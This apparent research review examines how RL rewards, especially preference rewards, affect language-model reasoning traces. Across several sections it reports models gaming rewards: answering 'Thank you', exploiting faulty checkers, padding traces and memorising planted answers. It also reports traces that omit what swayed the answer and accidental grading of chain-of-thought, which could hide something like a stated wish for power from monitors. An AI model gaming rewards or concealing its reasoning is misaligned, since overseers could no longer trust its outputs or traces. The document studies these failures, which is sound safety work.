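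Reward model quality is the factor with the best experimental support. Wang and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They applied RLHF after the policy had trained on mathematics and code, which is supposedly the dangerous order. The policy trained with the largest reward model scored about three points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the smallest, while code scores differed by less than one point. The smallest reward model also rewarded length, and the policy trained with it wrote longer answers.

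That smallest reward model may have produced over-optimisation as well. Its training tended to collapse early, and the team added techniques to keep it stable for longer. These are the best checkpoints from three versions of the run:

| Steps | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

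Between 550 and 950 training steps, the plain ArenaHard score rose, while the style-corrected score and the mathematics score both fell. This is the pattern expected from over-optimisation, but it isn't proof, because the differences are small and the longest run also used a technique that compressed extreme rewards. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these techniques, and even without a KL penalty.

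Size can't be the only factor, though, since DeepSeek's reward model was far larger and its policy still learned to exploit it. It may matter more whether the reward model can judge the prompts it is given. NVIDIA and Amazon both used prompts from HelpSteer3. NVIDIA's reward model had trained on comparisons for those very prompts, and reasoning improved. Amazon used a smaller, off-the-shelf reward model, and scientific reasoning got worse. Wang and colleagues also found that unfamiliar prompts destabilised training, sometimes until it collapsed. In an early run they left mathematics prompts in, and the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%. The reward model probably judged mathematics less accurately than a program that checks the answer.

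The number of training steps surely matters, but the figures are hard to compare. NVIDIA trained for about 800 steps and saw gains, while DeepSeek stopped at 400 for fear of losses. Each NVIDIA step covered 128 prompts with eight answers each. DeepSeek describes a step as 32 questions with 16 answers each, which is half as many answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve depends on how far the policy moved, which neither step count measures.

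Model size explains less about the effect of preference training than it seemed to in 2022. Bai and colleagues' small models lost capability and their large ones gained it, but NVIDIA's 8B model gained more than its 14B model on most of these tests, perhaps because it had more unfinished answers to fix. The clearest plot of a falling capability comes from DeepSeek's model, which is the largest of them all.

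A preference against messy reasoning explains very little of these results. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward and NAVER's reward did not score the reasoning trace, yet reasoning or coding performance still slipped. NVIDIA's reward did not score the trace either, except when the model failed to finish, and that model's scores rose. Any harm in the first two cases must have come through the final answers, the shared weights or the training method.

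## What happens when the reward is computed on the reasoning trace?

If training damages reasoning because graders dislike messy traces, hiding the trace from the grader should prevent the damage. Most of the experiments closest to testing this reward correctness or readability instead of human preference. One uses a preference reward, but it also changes things other than what the grader can see.

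### A reward for staying in one language

Before R1, DeepSeek built an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward checked only the final answer and the markers around the trace, not the text between them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and that the count of words suggesting second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. Part of the rise in these words is due to responses growing much longer, but it still fits the prediction that answer-only scoring makes doubt and backtracking more common when they help.

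The traces were hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. R1's language reward was meant to fix this:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is one of the simplest forms of trace scoring. It scores how the reasoning reads, regardless of whether it is right. To measure its effect, DeepSeek trained a distilled seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly worse. DeepSeek still kept the reward because people prefer traces they can read.

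So rewarding a human preference about traces lowered performance slightly, though with only one model tested, the coding loss could be noise. The reward also put only mild pressure on the reasoning, since a trace full of dead ends gets the full reward as long as it is all in the right language.

### Checking every claim in the trace

A harsher test comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small reasoning models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, to answer questions without making things up. For long answers, a grader model split the text into separate factual claims and checked each one against reference documents. A response earned 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for garbled text and for answers with little information. They tried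 three ways of handling the trace:

- The grader checked every claim in the whole trace.
- The grader ignored the trace and checked only the answer.
- The model wrote a trace and then a short summary of its reasoning, and the grader checked the summary.

Checking the whole trace improved results on Facts Grounding, which asks questions about a supplied document, but worsened them on LongFact, which asks for long factual answers without one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grader treated steps that were tentative or later corrected as final claims and marked them false.

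The scoring rule makes this explanation plausible. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with six claims earns the reward 74% of the time. If the grader also checks 20 claims in the trace, the figure drops to 26%. This assumes that the all-or-nothing rule covered traces too, as the formula for long answers implies. The easiest way for training to raise the chance of earning the reward is to make the model consider fewer possibilities. The model has less to guess when it is given a document, which is probably why the same check did no harm on Facts Grounding.

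Whole-trace checking was also expensive, so the team dropped it. These are the accuracy figures for the other two conditions, in per cent:

| Test | MiMo before | Trace ignored | Trace summarised | Qwen3 before | Trace ignored | Trace summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding | 35.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 47.1 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| FactScore (facts from memory) | 1.0 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
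| LongFact | 32.0 | 43.0 | 51.5 | 38.0 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 36.5 | 43.3 | 45.9 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 45.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 49.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.2 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 47.5 |

Neither condition consistently scores higher. Wang and colleagues prefer the summaries, partly because they found only marginal gains on Facts Grounding when the grader ignored the trace. That is hard to reconcile with their table, where ignoring the trace more than doubled MiMo's score and beat the summaries for both models. FactScore and LongFact used 100 questions each, so gaps of several points could be due to chance. The scoring also counts a refusal as correct on long questions, and the trained models made far fewer claims per answer, so some of the improvement comes from saying less.

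The study rewarded factual accuracy rather than human preference. It is still the best support for the idea that a grader can penalize exploration, because the harm seems to come from a grader that mistakes a guess for an assertion. A person skimming a long trace could easily make the same mistake.

### Scoring each step

Process rewards also score the reasoning trace. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Reward models trained on such labels are good at choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in a standard mathematics set. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, a majority vote 57.4%, and the reward model's pick 62.6%.

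Training a policy on the same scores went badly under the usual rule, which credits each step with its own score plus all later scores. *Stop Summation* includes an example attempt at a problem about rotating a complex number, with three thinking steps followed by six solving steps. The first mistake is in step 5.

| Step | Part | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
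| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training makes the thinking steps much more likely and the solving steps less likely, even though the attempt failed. If this happens often enough, the policy learns to produce thinking steps without ever solving the problem. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training collapsed at about step 25. By step 80, the average score on five sets of maths problems was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

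Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with something close to the minimum. They call the method PURE, and it reweights the scores before adding them up:

new score_i = score_i · exp(−score_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−score_j / T)

The lower a step's score, the more weight it gets. As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one is then credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In the example, steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70. The table's last column uses T = 1, which spreads the weight over more steps, while the training runs used T = 0.1. With either value, opening with a lot of thinking can't earn credit for an attempt that goes wrong.

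This worked much better. The average rose to 49.3% with process rewards alone, 48.3% with verifiable rewards alone, and 53.3% with process rewards plus known answers for a tenth of the problems. Runs with process rewards also needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. But nearly all of the combination's lead comes from AMC23, a 40-question competition test, where it scored 82.5% and the others 60.0%. On the remaining four tests, the averages are 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%. The combination also came first on the other two base models, by two to three points.

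The minimum delayed the exploitation of the reward model but didn't prevent it. In the run with process rewards alone, the true success rate fell sharply at about training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The policy had learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a polite phrase can't reflect the missing solution, and the phrase itself contains no mistakes. In another variant, a badly chosen baseline penalised answers with many steps, and the policy learned to put everything into a single very long step.

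Adding a few known answers made this kind of exploitation much less of a problem. But in one run with doubled process rewards, the answer checker accepted some long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

These failures don't look much like the one the argument predicts. The scores came from correctness labels, and summing them led the policy to think too much rather than too little. The failures do relate to the question-answering study, because a grader that judges statements one at a time favours statements that can't be wrong over real attempts at a solution, which always can be. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models, including process reward models, for reasoning tasks because it had found them too easy to exploit.

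### Preference rewards for the answer alone

Answer-only scoring also works with preference rewards. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), researchers at Meta and two universities told Llama 3 8B Instruct to write down its thoughts before responding, and sampled eight outputs for each instruction. A judge model compared only the responses. The outputs with the best and worst responses, including their thoughts, then became a pair for DPO. The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds, and trained a comparison model the same way but without thoughts.

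| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original, answering directly | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| Original, told to think first | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Trained to answer directly | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Trained to think first | 52.5 | 37.3 |

The figures are win rates in per cent on two sets of open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4. Thinking lowered win rates at first, and the thinking model needed at least two rounds of training to overtake the model that answered directly. The four-point lead on AlpacaEval is a best case, and with a more general instruction to think, the lead after four rounds was under two points.

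Performance on grade-school maths fell after training. The original model was right 69.7% of the time when told to give only the number. One of the models trained to answer directly got 51.3% under the same instruction, and the thinking models did worse still. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved maths, which the team suggests is the likely reason. Part of the drop could also come from the trained models following the instruction more closely, since the original model often included some arithmetic in its reply anyway. But the thinking models' loss can't come from the judge penalising their thoughts, because the judge never received them.

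The thoughts also changed, although they weren't scored. Over four rounds they shrank by 61% with the general instruction and by 30% with one that asked for a draft and a critique. Scoring only the answers could still shorten the thoughts, because shorter thoughts may have accompanied better responses.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a larger comparison. They fine-tuned four models, two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on examples from a stronger model, then trained them on about 7,500 real user requests with a reward model fitted to human preferences. These thinking models wrote a reasoning trace that the reward model couldn't see. Each had a partner trained on the same examples and prompts without a trace. When trained with GRPO, the thinking models averaged 3.3 to 8.2 points higher than their partners across three chat tests.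 In a blind test, human judges preferred one thinking model to its partner on 62% of 50 prompts.

The maths results are more useful for testing the argument. A model without a separate trace presumably puts its working in the answer, where the reward model can read it. That makes the comparison a rough test of hidden against visible reasoning, with a preference reward in both cases. These are the scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 hard problems, before and after GRPO:

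| Starting model | Hidden trace, before | After | No hidden trace, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 19.4 | 13.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.0 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40.6 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 62.6 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 65.8 |

Preference training improved maths in all eight cases, and the gains were larger when the reward model could read the working. If letting the reward model read the working damaged it, those gains should have been smaller.

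That counts against the argument, but the comparison is confounded. The models without a hidden trace started lower, so they had more to regain. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 74.6% before Bhaskar, Ye and Chen fine-tuned it, and its GRPO gains recovered only part of what it lost in fine-tuning. Their reward model also scored ordinary worked solutions, which are tidy to begin with, rather than long traces full of dead ends.

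By contrast, three of the four thinking models and three of their four partners got slightly worse on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, though none scored above 12%. IFEval scores fell for seven of the eight models. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which can't reliably tell whether an answer obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas".

The choice of reward model mattered too. Bhaskar and colleagues write that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. But when they used a newer and generally stronger one, the thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.7% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 61.1% before GRPO and 61.7% with the original reward model, even as its chat scores rose.

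GPT-4.1-mini compared reasoning traces from before and after training. At first, the model being trained tended to lay out sections in order and fill them in. After training, it listed the constraints, grouped ideas, made a plan and went back to revise it. This kind of untidy work became more common under a preference reward computed without the reasoning trace, although preference training supposedly removes it.

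However, hiding the trace doesn't make the reward harder to exploit. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, 96% of the thinking model's responses contained it, compared with 19% of its partner's. By step 100, both were at about 95%.

### When laboratories graded traces by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep reasoning traces hidden from graders, because optimising a trace can make it less informative about the model's reasoning. Each has exposed traces to graders by accident at least once. These accidents are the only cases here that involve frontier models, but neither company measured how they affected the quality of the reasoning.

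In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the graders with access included preference models, so the practice criticized in the argument has occurred in real training.

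This case provides very little evidence about the effect. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but that it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic reports no version of the model trained without the error to compare it with.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier error that exposed the reasoning trace in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and a case with Claude Opus 4 that seems to have come from unclear priorities. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, argues that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error. (If 8% of inputs are affected, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about once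 in 4,000 tries.) A more thorough check would be to alter only the trace and see whether the reward changes.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces out of training. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been reading them too. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes what OpenAI found. The graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores used in the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, meaning complete attempts at a task. OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence that this had done no clear damage:

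- Graders with access to the trace agreed with graders without it about as often as two trace-blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other.
- A score for how well an observer can follow a model's behaviour from its trace stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score, but it didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
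- In separate experiments, various amounts of training with graded traces failed to change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the trace sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts are about effects too small for these measurements to detect. Two trace-blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison couldn't detect a grader whose score changed in 1% of cases because of the trace. Even 1% could matter in a very large training run. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 1% of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any published experiment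 on the subject.

Training could also remove a rare kind of content without changing the averages. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces and gets a lower score each time. This would involve only about 15 trajectories in a million. (The review's figure of 1.5 in 10,000 is ten times too high.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while every general measure stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at around 3%. A rare but valuable reasoning habit could vanish unnoticed in the same way, but none of the measurements tested for that.

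Accidental grading may not be the main way training affects traces. Redwood points out that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass on habits the older models learned when graders read their traces. It also notes that rewarding answers can change how a model writes its trace. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading isn't the main reason. He guesses that the models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which graders are meant to see.

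## Does reward make reasoning shorter or easier to break?

Critics who say that training truncates reasoning can mean several things. A token limit cuts the model off before it finishes reasoning. A length penalty lowers the reward for every token, so the model learns to write less. In early commitment, the model writes a full-length trace but settles on an answer near the start and only defends it after that.

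Token limits and length penalties rarely come from human preferences. Developers set limits because computing time is finite, and they add penalties to make models cheaper and faster. Raters have mostly favoured longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the reward gained in RLHF came from writing longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement. In 2025, NVIDIA's smallest reward model still scored long answers higher, and the policy trained with it learned to write them.

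That bias applies to text the raters can see. Hidden thoughts can still shrink. In Meta's *Thinking LLMs*, they shrank by up to 61%, although the judge read only the answers. Early commitment is the most likely of the three to come from preferences, because raters may like an answer that sounds sure from its first line. But most of the evidence on it comes from studies of planted hints and faulty answer checks.

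### What a length penalty removes

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.0001 points for each token it writes. The model habitually checks its work, which takes 800 tokens and raises its accuracy by four percentage points. The check loses 0.08 points and gains 0.04 on average, so training removes it even though it makes the model more accurate. If the penalty per token were half as large, the loss and gain would be equal. On harder problems, the same check might raise accuracy by 15 percentage points, which would more than make up for the penalty. But the model could keep the check for those problems only if it could tell which ones were hard.

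GRPO can greatly amplify a small length penalty. For example, four correct answers to an easy question might be 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 tokens long and receive rewards of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84 after the penalty. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Whenever all the answers are right, or all of them are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so the model learns only from length.

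*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) has an example of how badly this can go. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, with an extra term added to the correctness reward. The training method normally throws away any group of answers with identical rewards, since there is nothing to learn from them. But the extra term made the scores differ even when every answer was wrong, so those groups stayed in. The two runs below differ only in whether the filter looked at the total score or at correctness:

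| Filter looks at | Accuracy, before → after 40 steps | Mean length in tokens, first → last step |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 71.6% → 16.0% | 265.6 → 13.7 |
| Correctness | 71.4% → 76.3% | 270.8 → 309.7 |

An answer of 14 tokens is too short to show any working. The first policy had evidently learned to earn the extra reward term without solving the problems. This is the most extreme loss of reasoning in any of these experiments, and human preferences did not contribute to it.

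### Length bias inside the algorithm

Training can change the length of a trace even when the reward doesn't depend on length. GRPO as published divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.002 in a 500-token answer but only −0.0002 in a 5,000-token one. Right answers are reinforced more strongly per token when they are short, so training favors longer wrong answers and shorter right ones.

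Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. (Without the second division, the four correct answers above would get advantages between +0.03 and −0.03.) They trained a small Qwen model both ways on competition maths, with a verifiable reward. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after gains in reward had slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, responses grew less and wrong answers became considerably shorter, without lowering reasoning scores. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in a newer Qwen model trained with GRPO, although harder questions could also produce that pattern.

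Preference training can have the same flaw. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. The division works the same way whether the advantage comes from an answer key or a reward model.

As DeepSeek-R1-Zero's scores rose during training, its traces grew longer and used words like "wait" more often. The finding also weakens the popular view that these changes reflect better reasoning, since part of the growth in length may come from the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model already used such words before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained them. Reconsidering a step may still help on some problems, but the number of times a model does so is a poor measure of how well it reasons.

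### What to do with unfinished traces

A reasoning trace that hits the token limit has no final answer, so a simple checker marks it wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats this penalty as noise because the reasoning may have been sound up to the cutoff. Its first fix was to leave unfinished samples out of the update. This change alone raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain GRPO from 30% to 36%.

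The second remedy was a gradual penalty. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens, and then:

length reward = (16,384 − length) / 4,096

ByteDance's length penalty grows gradually and reaches −1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. At 18,432 tokens the penalty is −0.5, so a right answer of that length still scores 0.5. If an 800-token check raises accuracy by four percentage points, it adds 0.08 to the average reward. The check incurs no penalty in a trace of ordinary length, but close to the limit it lowers the reward by about 0.2, so training would remove it only there. Adding this penalty raised the model's score from 38% to 41%, but the team added its changes cumulatively, so the gains might differ in another order.

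In *VL Norm* (2025), however, neither of these remedies helped a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number. Leaving out unfinished samples produced the longest responses of all, probably because the model was no longer penalized for running over the limit.

*EasyPPO* (2026) explains how this can escalate in PPO. If the policy and the value function are both trained only on finished samples, the policy maximises its reward given that it finishes, and has no incentive to finish. A policy that finishes one attempt in ten and gets it right would have a perfect score. In the experiment, rewards among finished attempts rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. The fix was to train the value function on every sample and exclude unfinished ones only from the policy's updates.

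All of these runs used correctness checks. NVIDIA's preference stage is a rare case that combined a length limit with a preference reward. It capped response length and usually gave unfinished responses low scores, and the shorter reasoning traces came with better results.

### Are longer traces better?

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) sampled 50 traces from DeepSeek-R1 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Multiplication showed a similar pattern for numbers of seven to twelve digits, where medium-length traces were the most accurate. R1 always succeeded with smaller numbers and nearly always failed with larger ones. On AIME, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss also rose and then fell with length, even though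 gpt-oss writes much shorter traces and doubles back far less than R1.

Comparing traces for the same problem rules out the explanation that harder problems produce both longer traces and more wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the extra length caused the mistakes. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong answers may have longer traces. The model may take a wrong turn and keep going because it can't find a solution, or it may find the right answer and then reject it. In one trace, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people round a table with three of them together. It got the correct answer, 720, on its first pass, but by its 20th reconsideration it was getting 480.

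They also cut traces off, which is a better test of whether the length is needed. On grade-school maths, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average when allowed to finish. Making it stop early and answer saved nearly half the tokens with little loss of accuracy. So a lot of R1's thinking on easy problems is unnecessary, but we can infer little from this about hard ones.

R1 doesn't adjust its length on request. Told to think for anything from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens on AIME problems, it used roughly 8,000. Marjanović and colleagues therefore tried training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep to a budget on Countdown, by adding a point to the correctness reward in one of two ways:

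- A point for any response under the budget produced very short responses. A short guess earned as much for being short as a long solution earned for being right.
- A point for landing within 100 tokens of the budget worked better. The model kept to its budget, and its accuracy rose when it had more tokens to use. It was still less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone.

The published example from the second model shows how it kept to the budget. It had to make 18 from 73, 91 and 36 in about 300 tokens. It first tried (73 − 91) + 36, which equals 18, but it miscalculated and moved on. It then found (36 + 73) − 91 and worked through that sum five times, stating as it did so that it had stayed within 300 tokens. The reward favored a certain amount of text, and repetition is an easy way to produce it.

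A long trace can also consist of many attempts that each stop too soon. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), researchers at Tencent called this underthinking. They found that reasoning models often drop a promising approach after a few lines and start another, especially in answers that turn out wrong. They improved accuracy without any training by making words that introduce a new approach less likely during sampling. If a grader's dislike of dead ends had the same effect, it could help on some problems, which would weaken the argument that dead ends should always be protected.

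Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) often comes up in this debate, but it can't show the effect of preference training because it tested finished models rather than checkpoints from before and after that training. It found that reasoning models solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi at small sizes but failed completely at larger ones. Near the point of failure, their reasoning traces got shorter even though they had tokens left. Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that writing out every move (32,767 for a tower of 15 discs) can exceed a model's output limit.

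### Early commitment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for the moment when a model settles on its answer. At the end of each reasoning step, they inserted the marker that closes the reasoning trace and opens the answer, then measured the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Entropy falls as the probabilities become more concentrated, from 0.69 for an even split between two tokens to 0.06 for a split of 99 to 1. Low entropy early in the trace means that the model has already more or less chosen its answer.

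They created shortcuts in three ways. For maths, these were:

- The prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was such-and-such, and gave the right answer.
- During training with a verifiable reward, each question's number was also its answer.
- During training, a faulty checker accepted any answer divisible by five.

A trace counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the fault. Confidence tended to be high early in shortcut traces, while it rose gradually in the others. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, a random shortcut trace had a higher early-confidence score than a random non-shortcut trace 78% of the time with the professor's hint and 87% with the numbered questions. Shortcuts were harder to detect in code. GPT-4o, which read the traces, was worse than the early-confidence score at detecting this model's shortcuts in all six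 combinations of task and shortcut.

A model should be sure early when the question is easy, but Zhang and colleagues used difficult maths questions, where immediate certainty is more suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train on preferences, but they tested two highly ranked reward models. The test set was split evenly between right and wrong answers, and between honest reasoning and shortcuts. Among the maths answers the reward models accepted, the share that were right was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share that were reached honestly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models favour fluent shortcut reasoning, but the gap doesn't prove that. If a grader ignored honesty, half of the answers it accepted would be honest, so it would produce the same gap if 59.4% of them were right. The safer conclusion is that reward models struggle to tell honest reasoning from shortcuts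 in the text, which would let preference training reinforce shortcuts unintentionally.

### Testing for brittleness

"Brittle" can describe reasoning that fails any of several tests. A researcher can cut or alter the reasoning trace, or change an irrelevant detail in the problem, and see whether the answer changes. A researcher can also check whether the trace contradicts the answer.

In the first test, the reasoning is fragile if a small edit to a sound trace changes the answer. But an unchanged answer doesn't always show that the reasoning is robust, because a model that gives the same answer without most of the trace may not have been using it. R1's answers to grade-school problems mostly stayed the same when half the tokens in their traces were removed. This suggests that shorter traces could save compute, but also that the traces may not show how R1 reached its answers.

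Chua and Evans found that irrelevant cues, such as a professor's opinion, switched reasoning models' answers in about 10–30% of cases, compared with 1–5% from randomness and small changes in wording. Training can create this weakness. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers on data in which the question number revealed the answer. The model learned to use the number, and its performance fell when they removed the number or made it misleading.

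*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful evidence on contradictions between the trace and the answer. The researchers measured whether a model's steps logically support its answer, and found that models that did badly on this before reinforcement learning went on to memorise instead of learning. When trained on eight maths problems, a Llama model reached nearly its maximum training reward in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while a maths-trained Qwen model took 302 steps to reach that stage and gained 29.7 points.

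They also replaced the correct answers with wrong ones for up to 90% of the training problems. Llama's training reward rose almost as much as before. Sound reasoning would rarely lead to those wrong answers, so the model must have memorised them and written reasoning to fit them.

The Llama models' failure seems to come from their earlier training data rather than from preference training. They had been through DPO, while the general-purpose Qwen models were base models, but a Llama base model with no preference training also failed. Fine-tuning it on explicit reasoning traces reversed the failure, and extra pretraining on maths strengthened the effect. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the finished solutions didn't work. The reward in every run was verifiable or a stand-in for a verifiable one.

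Llama's outputs were also more varied than Qwen's throughout training. A model can try many different approaches and still write steps that don't support its answers.

### Do reasoning models disclose what swayed them?

A model can be easy to sway and still say what swayed it, and the professor test was one of several that Chua and Evans used to measure this. Just repeating the cue didn't count as disclosing it. These are the rates, in per cent of the answers that each cue had changed:

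| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | Best ordinary chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59 | 47 | 68 | 13 |
| A black square next to one option | 25 | 17 | 35 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 34 | 16 | 47 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model gave that as its reason for changing its answer. On most cues, the reasoning models were clearly more likely than the others to mention what had changed their answer, but outside the professor test they still usually omitted it.

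The reasoning models' traces were often two to five times as long as the ordinary models', so length alone might explain why they mentioned more cues. Chua and Evans checked this by also counting cases where a trace cited a cue that hadn't changed the answer. The reasoning models still did better. Asking the ordinary models to include every relevant factor in their reasoning made little difference.

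The results fit the idea that rewards for correct answers encourage models to disclose what influenced them, while rewards for pleasing text discourage it. A model that writes "the professor says C, but the arguments for C look weak" can weigh the two, and may get more questions right. Chua and Evans also speculate that later training teaches models which influences are acceptable to mention, and that deferring to a professor is more respectable than caving in to a user. If so, human preferences could affect what a reasoning trace leaves out. But the results compare released models, which differ in much more than their rewards.

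### Text that no longer does any work

Some of a reasoning trace may be vestigial. Suppose a model at first needs to write down each step of a task. Every time it succeeds, training makes the whole trace more likely, including the parts that didn't help. If the model later learns to find the answer without writing anything down, the steps remain because they no longer affect the reward. Harmless filler also remains at the optimum for answer-only scoring, because traces leading to the same answer keep their relative probabilities.

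Some of the text in R1's reasoning traces may be unnecessary. R1 rechecks assumptions it has already checked, sometimes word for word, and Marjanović and colleagues found more of this repetition on harder maths problems. On easy problems, R1 could do without some of its tokens. Neither finding proves this, because a recheck that usually changes nothing may occasionally catch a mistake. A proper test would remove particular passages, let the model continue from there, and measure how often the answer changed.

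Vestigial text makes traces harder to interpret. A trace can list good reasons that played no part in the answer, even without any attempt to deceive or a grader that favored those reasons. Rewarding correct answers is enough to produce such text, so its presence is not evidence that preference training damages reasoning. Training with a grader that prefers concise traces might even remove it.

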